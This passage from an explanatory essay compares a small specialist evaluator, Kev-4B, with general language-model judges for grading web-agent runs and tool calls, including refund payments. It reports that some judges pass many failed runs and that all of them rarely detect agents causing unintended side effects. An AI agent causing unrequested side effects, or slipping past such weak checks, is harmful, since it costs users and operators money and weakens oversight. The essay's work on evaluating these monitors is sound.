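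Advocates of general models can point to GTA and ToolTalk, where commercial models did better without any examples from those sources. The tests also used models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, which their developers have since replaced with stronger ones. A developer who prompts a general model can benefit from such progress by switching to the new one, whereas a specialist has to be retrained.

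Results from late 2026 don't settle the matter, but they show that a small evaluator may pass more failed runs. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (November 2026) compared Kev-4B, a small model that returns probabilities instead of text, with language models as judges of 292 web-agent runs. Kev-4B had the highest F1, 75.0%, because it recognised 88% of the successful runs, while the language models recognised between 35% and 65%. But only 65% of the runs it passed were successful, compared with 77% to 89% for the language models.

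By these percentages, Kev-4B passed about 43 of 200 failed runs, while none of the language models passed more than about 18. A developer who wants to keep good runs for training might prefer Kev-4B, but a shop that wants to stop wrong refunds should prefer the stricter judges. Raising Kev-4B's threshold above 0.5 would make it stricter too, but it would also reject more good runs.

Unintended side effects were hard for every judge to detect. The language models reached an F1 of only 27% to 34%, and Kev-4B flagged none at the standard threshold. Only 19 runs had side effects, so the exact figures are uncertain. All the judges were good at spotting agents that repeated themselves, with F1 scores of 84% to 90% for the language models. Repetition is visible in the list of actions, but to recognise a side effect, a judge has to know what the user didn't ask for.

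A larger general model doesn't fix every weakness either. Ma, Wang and colleagues measured the derivation gap over all the correct values in FC-RewardBench that don't appear in the conversation. It was 12.3 points for Qwen3.8-27B and 0.6 for the older, smaller Qwen3-8B. DeRef's notes helped both models, so the information a judge is given can matter more than whether it is a specialist.

Most of this evidence comes from comparing pairs. A shop that wants to block wrong refunds has to judge one call at a time, so it would have to test any of these evaluators on individual calls from its own agent.

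Whether to train a specialist judge or prompt a general model depends mostly on how stable the tools are and how many calls need judging. A company that runs the same tools millions of times and has a record of past mistakes could reasonably train a specialist, if it also tests that judge on requests that need no tool call. A small company that has three tools, or a company that often adds new tools, has more reason to prompt a general model.

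A company can also combine the two, with a specialist ranking the many routine calls and a large model checking every payment. The large model should check payments regardless of the specialist's score, because otherwise it would miss the wrong refunds that the specialist approves. Irreversible calls were rare in Anthropic's sample, so a company whose agent makes a similar mix of calls would seldom have to pay for the large model. A refund agent makes payments far more often and would need more of these checks, but each one protects real money.
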